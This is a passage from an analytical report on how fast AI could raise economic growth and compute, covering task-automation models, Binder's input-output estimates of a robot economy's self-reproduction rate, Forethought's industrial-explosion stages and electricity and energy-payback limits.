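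In all the simulations, the explosion happens only after the last weak links are automated, which is too late to help build human-level AI. In a working paper (2026), Jones similarly thinks that any large acceleration requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

### When physical work is the weak link

The tasks that are hardest for AI may be those that must be done in person. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings working paper, divides the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they require a lot of thought. The intelligence sector is large, since about 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move freely between them.

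If the two sectors' outputs are complements (the elasticity between them is below 1), the gains from extra intelligence level off. For example, smarter controllers in a car factory reduce scrap and speed up the line until the machinery reaches its mechanical limits. Suppose each sector accounts for half of all spending, the elasticity is 0.5 and physical output stays fixed. By the formula above, even infinite intelligence would at most double the economy's output. Kording and Marinescu simulated AI capital that doubles every six months, and wages still levelled off some time after AI had replaced every worker in the intelligence sector.

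Automating the whole intelligence sector would be close to human-level AI, as this report uses the term, so less capable AI would stay below this ceiling. But the ceiling holds only while other inputs stay fixed. As AI takes over office work in the model, people crowd into physical work. If some of them became electricians and builders, they could help build data centres and power stations, and physical output could rise before capable robots arrived. However, the model assumes that workers can switch jobs freely, while retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years.

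The most important assumption is the elasticity of substitution between the sectors, which the paper takes from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing. If remote services can replace physical goods and personal contact more easily than those estimates imply, growth in AI can keep raising output even with physical production fixed. It is hard to see how this would work for a chip factory, since better software can raise the factory's yield but can't replace it.

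### The case for a large boost

Erdil and Besiroglu review three arguments for explosive growth, which they define as growth of more than 30% a year, and nine against. Two of the three arguments in favour require AI that can replace workers generally. One combines automated research with reinvestment, as described earlier. The other is that the economy could manufacture AI systems to serve as workers. They estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000 if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. An economy that saves 20% of its output could then add workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year, even with no improvement in technology. If the brain is ten times faster, which is also plausible, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used. Those prices have been halving about every two and a half years, but the estimate leaves out the cost of robots.

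Their third argument, the only one that applies before human-level AI, is that automating a substantial share of tasks can raise output so much that growth becomes explosive for a while, even with people still in critical jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks and moving everyone to the remaining 10% would raise output a hundredfold, which is growth of 58% a year if it happens over ten years. Automating 80% of tasks would mean growth of 38% a year over ten years, or 11% a year over thirty.

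They trust this argument less than the other two, because nobody knows what share of tasks will remain expensive to automate, and the change could take so long that growth never looks explosive. They take the objection about regulation seriously but think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers still got machines and blueprints out. However, a rule that keeps people in charge of courtrooms and hospitals doesn't have to stop a technology from spreading abroad. It makes those jobs weak links by law, and it may be easy to enforce.

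### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table shows how changing three assumptions raises the gain from 19% to a factor of 100. Jones's 19% corresponds to automating half of the economy at an elasticity of 0.2, with no workers moving to the remaining tasks. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 increases the gain to a factor of 2. If all the workers also move to the remaining tasks, the gain is a factor of 4. Automating 90% of tasks instead of 50% then raises it to a factor of 100.

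The share of tasks automated accounts for most of the gap, and it depends on how capable AI is. An AI that had cheaply automated 90% of all tasks, including physical ones, would be close to human level or past it and would have good robots. The hundredfold figure is therefore a poor guide to growth before AI reaches that level. For weaker AI, the 50% row seems more relevant, with gains of 1.2 to 4 times at elasticities up to 0.5. Even a fourfold gain equals only seven months of recent growth in effective compute.

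The elasticity is hard to pin down because the two sides interpret the same kind of evidence differently. Most studies estimate how easily capital as a whole replaces labour, with results from about 0.3 to 0.9. Erdil and Besiroglu apply these figures directly to substitution between tasks, and think values below about a third are probably too low. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits, because firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than one task is for another. Their reasoning seems right, and it favours the smaller gains. Still, even at an elasticity of 0.2, automating 80% of tasks would multiply output by 7.5 if all workers moved to the remaining tasks.

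Critics of the slow forecasts mostly object to the use of past data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks equally, though companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that investment could multiply. These omissions probably make its predicted growth too slow. But correcting them would mostly change what happens once AI can already do research or replace workers, so they matter more for the later stages.

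Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to robots. Bayesian Investor predicts general-purpose robots as good as typical workers around the end of this decade, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. On this view, the partly automated economy doesn't last long. Bayesian Investor also argues, much like Restrepo, that the remaining human tasks may not hold back industrial expansion. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that could take decades to automate include comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. Of these, only the electrical work has much to do with chips or power stations.

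### Coal and land

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of an economy escaping a weak link, which was land. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson reconstructed English growth over several centuries. They found no productivity growth before 1600, when wages rose only if the population fell. Productivity then improved for two hundred years. Growth accelerated around 1800, and wages rose more in sixty years than in the previous two hundred. Much of that acceleration came from land becoming less important to production, and only part came from faster productivity growth.

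Population and capital both grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and more expensive, but land rents stayed almost flat. Coal probably explains this, because a mine takes up far less land than the forests and pastures needed to supply the same energy as firewood or horse feed. The timing fits the spread of steam power, and Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that cities near coalfields grew faster, but only after 1750.

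If labour now limits growth as land once did, Britain's experience is encouraging for the economy-wide route. Britain still needed farms, so growth took off with only part of the land constraint gone. But the evidence that coal caused the takeoff is largely that the two happened at about the same time, and labour has far more varied uses than land did. AI may replace people in one industry while spending shifts to others, such as health care, that still need them. British output also grew by only about 2% a year during the Industrial Revolution, which was extraordinary at the time but is a normal rate for the United States today.

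### Evidence that could settle it

Better measurement could narrow the disagreement. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have affected them much. Evidence that machines had begun to take over 4% of the remaining tasks across the economy each year would support the faster scenario, if it came from a more reliable source than a chatbot's estimate. Surveys that follow displaced office workers could show how many move into scarce physical jobs and how well they do them, which makes a large difference to the results in the table.

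If AI's share of total spending falls as AI gets cheaper, as happened with computers, weak links are probably holding back the gains. A rising share is harder to interpret, because AI could be taking over new tasks or companies could just be investing ahead of demand.

Labour's share of national income, which has fallen little in the 2020s, is too broad a measure to show whether growth could help to build human-level AI. Labour's share of costs across AI's supply chain, from chip design and toolmaking to construction and electricity, would be more useful. If that share fell quickly, the supply of computing could become largely independent of human labour while most of the economy still relied on human workers. If it stayed high, more spending on AI would increasingly bid up the wages of engineers and electricians.

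## Input-output accounts: how fast machines could reproduce an economy

Input-output accounts record what each industry buys from all the others. Most growth models instead treat capital as a single substance, with no distinction between a bulldozer and a chip factory. Economists can use the accounts to work out whether an economy run by machines would have enough steel, electricity and machine tools to copy itself, and how long that would take.

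Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Around the same time, John von Neumann worked out how to calculate an economy's maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest it can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

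### A two-industry economy

In a simple example, an economy has only two industries, and robots do all the work. Each machine in the machine industry makes one new machine a year, using ten tonnes of steel. Each machine in the steel industry makes twenty tonnes of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The accounts for one year might look like this.

| | Machine industry | Steel industry |
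|---|---|---|
| Machines at work | 100 | 50 |
| Steel used | 1,000 tonnes | None |
| Output | 100 machines | 1,000 tonnes |

Of the 100 new machines, 15 replace worn-out ones and 85 add to the stock of 150, so the growth rate is 85/150, or 0.57 a year. This growth compounds continuously because new machines immediately help make more machines, so the stock is 76% larger after twelve months and doubles in about 1.2 years. At a rate of 0.69 a year, it would double every year.

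The economy grows this fast only with the right mix of industries. Suppose it started with 140 machines making machines and 10 making steel, and none could switch. The 10 steel machines would make 200 tonnes, enough for 20 new machines, so most of the machine industry would stand idle. Fifteen of the new machines would replace ones that wore out, and the economy would grow by about 3%. It would need to build up its steel industry before it could grow quickly.

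Higher machinery requirements and delays also lower the growth rate. If poorer ore doubled the machinery needed per tonne of steel, growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.40 a year. If instead every new machine sat idle for six months before starting work, growth would fall to 0.44.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* gives the materials that each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the buildings and equipment it needs. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the highest growth rate *g* at which the equation can balance. The solution also gives the best mix of industries, like the two-to-one split in the example.

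### The American economy without workers

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 American industries. It uses the government's 2017 tables, the latest detailed set, and official figures on buildings and equipment. Private industry has about $27 trillion of such assets, and Binder adds $7 trillion for the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry depends on.

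If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. But most factories are idle for much of the week. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, working round the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. At that level of production, the rate rises to 0.85. Running every plant for all 168 hours of the week would give a rate of 1.38, a theoretical ceiling.

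Robots and computers cost money, so Binder adds an industry for each. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production, because it needs much the same parts as a car. A robot can work almost continuously, so it replaces about four full-time workers, who each cost $70,000 a year. Firms therefore need roughly ten cents' worth of robot for each dollar they now spend per year on physical labour.

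For computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. People work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one worker takes less than a quarter of that computing power on average. A server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can then replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each.

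These costs barely slow growth. At emergency hours the growth rate falls from 0.85 to 0.79, and the economy still doubles in under eleven months. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times the computing, the rate would be 0.46 and doubling would take a year and a half. The computing requirement could be even higher, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At a hundred times the central estimate, the hardware to replace one worker would cost nearly five years' pay.

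The fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of output from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% and data centres only 0.5%.

Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States on these tables is also 0.54.

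All these figures assume full automation. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he argues that it could also operate robots. The calculation therefore applies to the step from human-level to superhuman AI, not to reaching human level, as do the growth models of full automation.

One possible exception is that robots could take over mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities before AI matched skilled professionals at everything else. The growth rate depends mainly on automating these industries, and doctors and lawyers matter little to it. Binder expects AI to match the professionals first, because an AI that can do every remote job should already be able to control a robot. Heavy industry also employs many engineers, planners and managers, whose work AI would have to do as well.

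### Mining, delays and consumption

Binder then adds the other costs of growth one at a time, so each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Yearly rate, present hours | Yearly rate, emergency hours | Yearly rate, every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
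| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Realistic depletion of metal ores lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is such a small industry. Doubling the world's capital stock would take about as much copper as has ever been mined, since nearly all of that copper is still in use. Mined ore has already declined from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%, and an economy five times as large would need about twice as much mining equipment per tonne. However, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

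Oil is harder to replace. Building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil. The table allows for this by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, but switching entirely to solar power with batteries would slow growth much more.

Delays slow growth because the economy could have used the same materials elsewhere. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, resources tied up for two years could otherwise have grown nearly fivefold. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to a factory that takes about a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

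Consumption makes the biggest difference to the doubling time, lengthening it from 14 months to 26 at emergency hours. The 26-month figure, which Binder offers only as an illustration, comes from a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. His later article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

### Methods suited to cheap labour

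The figures so far assume that robots use the same methods as American industry in 2017, which firms chose because workers were expensive. Binder finds considerably faster growth if firms can choose new methods. Factories without people don't need offices, payroll departments, staff lunches or driver's cabs. Removing these gives a rate of 0.88 at emergency hours, assuming that robots build as fast as the best projects today and that permits take no time. Like the other figures for new methods, this one leaves out consumption.

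Equipment could also be much less durable. At present interest rates, it makes sense to buy a machine that lasts thirty years. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold in that time, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all its useful life. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be a better investment. Less durable equipment, better management and a shift towards methods that use more labour raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

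With cheap robots, some of the best production methods may be old ones. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, so it now needs more capital per unit of output. As a result, the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If robots did the work, a mill design that once needed fifty workers could be a better investment than a modern one that needs five workers but far more machinery.

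To test this, Binder combined tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and used the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods. Adding the savings from offices, management and durability gives growth rates of up to 1.84 a year. Overall, he estimates a rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months. If consumption cut growth by the same proportion as before, doubling would take roughly eight to fifteen months.

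The lower end of that range has much better support. The figure is 1.12 when the calculation uses only old methods for goods that can be compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removes only what human workers need. The higher figures rely on comparisons of goods that have changed over the decades, and on estimates by the AI model Claude, made without measurements, of how flimsy each kind of equipment could be.

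### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy resembles the lopsided version of the two-industry example. It has plenty of houses, shops and hospitals, but makes too few machines and metals to grow near the maximum rate. To estimate how long the change would take, Binder built a second model with 71 industries, in which a planner decides what to build at each moment while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

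Machinery and metals output doubles within months because these industries start small. Energy output takes much longer to double, since energy is a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. With emergency hours and no construction delays, it doubles in 2.4 years. If new capital takes half a year to come into use and the economy reinvests up to half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Even with a one-year delay and 30% reinvestment, energy output doubles within seven years.

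Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. Investors would also compete for scarce machinery and construction workers, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first.

The assumptions about the planner are optimistic in some ways. The planner knows in advance which industries to expand, while real investors would hesitate and make mistakes, and has working designs for every robot and automated factory from the first day. On the other hand, by the time AI could do all this work, the economy would probably have built up some of the industries it needs.

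Growth could also start in one small part of the economy. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated industrial sector that reinvests everything it makes. The new sector matches the old economy after about five years if that share is 13%, and after about twelve even if it is only 0.1%, because exponential growth soon makes up for a small start.

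Even at these growth rates, one jump in AI like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 16 to 24 years if software and chip designs stood still. That jump requires a thousandfold increase in computation, or ten doublings of output if AI chips keep a constant share of it. The first two doublings would take 6.6 years with half-year delays and 50% reinvestment. With 2017 production methods, the remaining eight would take another nine years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, or seventeen at 0.32. Better production methods could cut those eight doublings to between three and ten years.

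AI could also keep taking a larger share of output, as it has in recent years. Data centres make up only 0.5% of Binder's fastest-growing economy. Raising that share tenfold would increase AI's computation as much as three doublings of the economy would, though it would slow growth somewhat.

### Better workers, then better robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a faster process in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs fully automated robot factories, and eventually builds with molecular-scale machines. Like Binder's calculation, it starts with AI that can do people's cognitive work.

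In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and coach them in real time. Forethought estimates that coaching would double output per worker, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers moving into physical jobs would double total output again. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold, within a few years according to a forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*.

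The tenfold figure looks high. The best firms probably do better partly because they employ better workers, so some of the gains overlap. Workers also need machines and materials. In Binder's data, running every plant every hour of the week only slightly more than doubles the growth rate, which suggests that existing equipment couldn't make close to ten times as much. Building the extra plants would take time, even with plenty of skilled workers.

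Forethought roughly estimates that, in the robot stage, factories that made only more factories might double in about two years, because American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year. It estimates that round-the-clock operation and better management could shorten this to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does the work of six manual labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, so it earns back its price in five months. But robot makers would also need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. Cheaper design and management work then shortens it to about one year.

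Binder reaches a similar doubling time without any new technology. Forethought expects robots to improve as factories make more of them, and estimates the effect from learning curves, which show how costs fall as production grows. Across the whole economy, costs have halved about every three doublings of production. Halving costs has taken between one and ten doublings in chemical industries, and only a fifth of a doubling in computer chips. Forethought guesses it will take one to five for robots.

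If robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. If the first three doublings take a year each and every three doublings halve the cost, the next three take a year and a half in total, and the three after that take nine months. Nine doublings, a 500-fold increase, would then take just over five years, instead of nine at constant cost. At the two ends of Forethought's range, nine doublings would take about two years or about seven.

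Forethought thinks growth could eventually speed up until robots doubled in days or weeks. It cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks, even though both have to build brains and bodies. These examples show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but unlike these animals, a robot economy would also have to build infrastructure such as power stations.

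The learning curves are weak evidence too. Costs in these industries fell partly because of research and cheaper inputs, and Forethought had no trustworthy data for robots. It also warns that if factories or infrastructure improved more slowly than robots, they would hold back the whole process. Still, manufacturers would very likely learn something while increasing production 500-fold, so Binder's assumption that production methods stay fixed is probably too pessimistic over more than a few doublings.

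### Who would buy the output

Nearly everything the economy makes today ultimately serves people's wants, and people want only so many cars. If people remain in charge, their demand might limit growth long before the supply of steel or energy does.

This seems unlikely in the early years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People might also want things most of them can't afford now, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Much of the output would go to investors, who would buy machines to make more machines.

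After that, competition could keep growth going. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the other's production after two years. A government worried about its neighbour's weapons factories might therefore reinvest more, even if its own citizens already had plenty of cars.

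But tenfold growth is only a little over three doublings, and ten times as much computation is about a third of a GPT-sized jump. For growth alone to provide a thousandfold increase, people would have to keep reinvesting long after everyone had become rich by today's standards. A society satisfied with its living standard might stop, but rival governments might continue, and so might AI companies if more computation still produced better AI.

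These forecasts also measure physical output, which doesn't translate easily into the GDP growth that economists usually predict. If machines made goods extremely cheap, the number of chips and power stations could rise much faster than GDP, and the number of chips matters more for AI than GDP does.

### Chips as a hidden bottleneck

Doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year could be much harder than doubling steel production, which is a fairly familiar problem, because advanced chips depend on a few specialised suppliers and equipment with long delivery times. Input-output tables may miss this difficulty. Official capital figures cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so the calculation assigns a chip factory the average capital needs of a group that also makes much simpler electronics.

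Binder replies that chips and robots are such a small part of the automated economy that even a tenfold rise in their cost would make no significant difference. But in his own table, tenfold costs reduce the rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46. High costs aren't the only problem, because more money can't immediately produce a machine that takes years to design and build. Nor can it replace all the trial production runs that, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, engineers need to find out why some chips fail.

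A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that energy limits growth far more than computing does, but acknowledges that chips and robots could become tighter limits as technology advances. A shortage of advanced chips wouldn't necessarily stop industry from growing, since the robots might manage with less computing or older chips. But it would mean that industrial growth did less to improve AI, because more steel and electricity do little for AI without chips.

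### Possible and likely

Grilo (2026) argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This fairly describes what input-output accounts can do. They give the maximum rate at which an economy could grow if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested enough of the output. They contain no evidence about when AI will be able to do that work or whether governments will allow it.

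Binder gives separate arguments that growth would be hard to stop. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, and even an agreement between the United States and China would fail if other countries built their own. Slow adoption might delay the process by a few years, which he considers minor compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. These arguments are plausible, but they are about politics, so the precision of the industrial data doesn't make them more certain.

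He also argues that the machines needn't do every task. If one task in twenty still needed people, workers could move to it, as in the task model, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But few of them could learn that task quickly if it were designing chipmaking equipment.

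## Energy supply: a limit on both routes

Data centres need electricity to run chips, and industry needs energy to make the steel, silicon and machines that growth requires. The chip-only route depends mainly on electricity for the chips, while the economy-wide route needs energy for both, because each doubling of the economy means making about as much steel, cement and machinery as already exists.

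### AI's share of today's electricity

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. World electricity demand rose by about 3% in 2025, according to the agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. If demand keeps growing at that rate until 2030, the 2030 forecast implies that data centres used a little under 2% of the world's electricity in 2025.

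AI may account for as much as half of this. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. World electricity use averages about 3,100 GW, so AI would use about 1% of it if every data centre ran at full power all the time, and somewhat less in practice.

The share is much larger in the United States. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) say their research firm was very accurate in forecasting that American AI would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW by 2026. A comment on the forum post *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* puts average American electricity use at about 500 GW, which would make AI's share 5% or 6%. Data centres caused half the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to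 Oil & Gas 360's *Data Centers Drove Half of U.S. Power Demand Growth in 2025*.

AI uses about 1% of the world's electricity, so its power use could rise about tenfold if it took 10% of existing supply, and about thirtyfold if it took 30%. Beyond that, total supply would have to grow. Forethought allowed for a hundredfold rise, but it started from a share of 0.1–0.3%, assuming that data centres used 1–1.5% of electricity and AI used 10–20% of that. Either AI's share has grown a lot since then, leaving less room for further growth, or the starting estimate was too low.

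If AI chip capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the hardware becomes 40% more efficient a year, as Epoch AI estimates, AI's power use will grow about 2.4-fold a year. Counting from the end of 2025, AI would use 10% of the world's electricity in under three years and 30% in about four. In the third year alone, it would need about another 230 GW. *IEA 2026 electricity report*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration, puts the expected growth of renewable generation at about 1,000 TWh a year, an average of only 115 GW, so AI would have to take much of its electricity from people and firms that use it now.

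The IEA expects much slower growth, partly because of shortages of chips and electrical equipment. It projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030.

Even a thirtyfold increase in power would provide only about half of a GPT-sized jump. Combined with the 200-fold efficiency gain that Forethought allows for today's kind of chip, it would multiply AI's computation by 6,000, slightly more than one jump. To go further, the chip-only route would need a new kind of chip or a larger energy supply.

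A ceiling on power would slow AI progress but wouldn't stop it. If better software kept tripling what the same amount of computation can do each year, and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, compared with tenfold now. Growth might be slower, since software researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments.

### Waiting for power, or paying for it

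Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* argues that energy now limits AI more than chips do. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and warned that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for such rapid growth. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the operator of the main Texas grid forecasts a power shortfall in summer 2028, and that PJM, which runs the largest American grid, couldn't buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand.

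*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), the most detailed forecast, projects that American data centre additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW a year by 2030. The grid is gaining only about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can rely on when demand peaks, and other new customers need some of it. Solar farms and batteries each add more than 20 GW a year of nominal capacity, but solar adds little reliable capacity because solar farms all produce at the same hours, and each additional four-hour battery helps less than the one before. On these figures, the American grid will have no spare capacity by 2027.

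A data centre takes much less time to build than the equipment that powers it. The waiting times below come from Ontiveros and colleagues, Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*.

| Project | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Large data centre | 18–24 months |
| Delivery of a gas turbine or a power station's transformer | 3–4 years, up from about 18 months |
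| Complete gas power station | At least 4 years |
| Grid connection for a large new source of electricity | Over 5 years |
| High-voltage transmission line | 7–10 years or more |

Buyers may be able to shorten these waits by paying more, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Power generation makes up about 7% of a data centre's cost and chips 60–70%, according to Dwarkesh Podcast, so an AI company that paid twice as much for generation would raise its total costs by only about 7%. Chips also lose most of their value within about three years, so leaving them idle is usually worse than overpaying for power.

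If AI companies paid double for gas turbines, the extra money could build a lot of factories. The three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion from roughly 100 GW of gas turbines over five years, so doubling the price would bring in another $100 billion. That would cover twenty years of their combined investment, which is about $5 billion a year.

AI companies are already paying to avoid the grid. Ontiveros and colleagues expect that from 2028 well over half of new American data centres will generate their own power, often with fuel cells or piston engines, which are quicker to install than large turbines. Some also accept more interruptions. Many of Meta's AI data centres have no backup generators and aim to run only 99% of the time. Dwarkesh Podcast also cites a Duke study which found that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours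 a year.

The IEA is less confident about on-site power than Ontiveros and colleagues. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation at the world's data centres by 2030, whereas they expect a market of more than 50 GW a year in the United States by 2029. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, because it has no grid as backup. Turbine orders also rose by 70% in 2025, so the IEA doubts that building on site is necessarily faster.

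The evidence so far suggests that buyers can get the power they need by paying for it. American AI's power demand rose about ninefold in three years despite repeated warnings of a crunch, and the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But this was possible partly because AI was small compared with the energy industry, so data centre builders could reuse power equipment from closed steel mills and car factories, buy turbines that would have gone to other customers and hire electricians from other projects.

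Supplying enough power gets harder as AI grows. If data centre additions reached 84 GW a year, five years of turbine production would cover little more than one year of additions. Turbine makers are wary of expanding because demand collapsed after they did so in the early 2000s. Workers could also run short. Scaling up from one site in Texas, Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that building 100 GW of data centres would take about 417,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. For a few more years, buyers can probably get enough power for AI to keep growing by paying higher prices. After that, they would be paying to expand a large part of heavy industry, and the chip-only route would start to look like the economy-wide one.

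### Energy payback time

Partial automation probably won't put much strain on the energy supply for the rest of the economy. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth will raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because most of the growth will be in services, which use little energy. The strain would come later, if robots began to expand heavy industry at the speeds Binder calculates.

An economy growing that fast has to spend a lot of its energy on building new sources of energy. Energy payback time is how long an energy system runs before it has produced the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, payback takes ten days. Even if everything else were free, an economy that ran on these panels could grow no faster than

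maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

which here is 0.1 a day. With continuous compounding, the number of panels would double about every seven days.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder extends this idea to every industry in the American accounts. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace itself, including whatever its suppliers use. He assumes that robots do all the work at emergency hours and that firms no longer need offices or other facilities for human staff. He compares today's energy mix with an economy in which large solar farms supply the power and electricity replaces fossil fuels.

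| | Today's energy mix | Electrified solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Payback: electricity | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Payback: oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Payback: machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Payback: iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Payback: computing | 0.03 years | 0.03 years |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

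Electricity's payback time rises from a month to about 1.6 years. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the needs of other industries lower the limit to 0.48. The economy then doubles in about 17 months instead of 7. If computing kept a constant share of output, a thousandfold increase in computation would take about 14 years instead of 6.

With today's energy mix, even completely free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

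The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives similar results using projected costs for 2030 and today's production methods. Growth falls from 0.79 a year with fossil fuels to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries. Four hours of storage won't last through the night, so a solar economy that worked round the clock would grow more slowly. The advantage of fossil fuels would shrink as the easy deposits ran out. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, growth would fall to 0.58. Coal is plentiful, but Binder warns that burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

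All these rates also assume that the economy already has the right mix of industries. It would reach that mix only after the slow first doubling of energy output, which would take four to five years.

### Solar panels that last a year

Today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, but different panels could make this time much shorter. Most of the material in a panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Durability is worth little in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designs a system to last one year. Its panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll and staple to the ground, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over a field.

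By Binder's figures, a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. The rest of the system needs far more energy than the film. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. With a 3,000-kilometre line, it takes 28 days.

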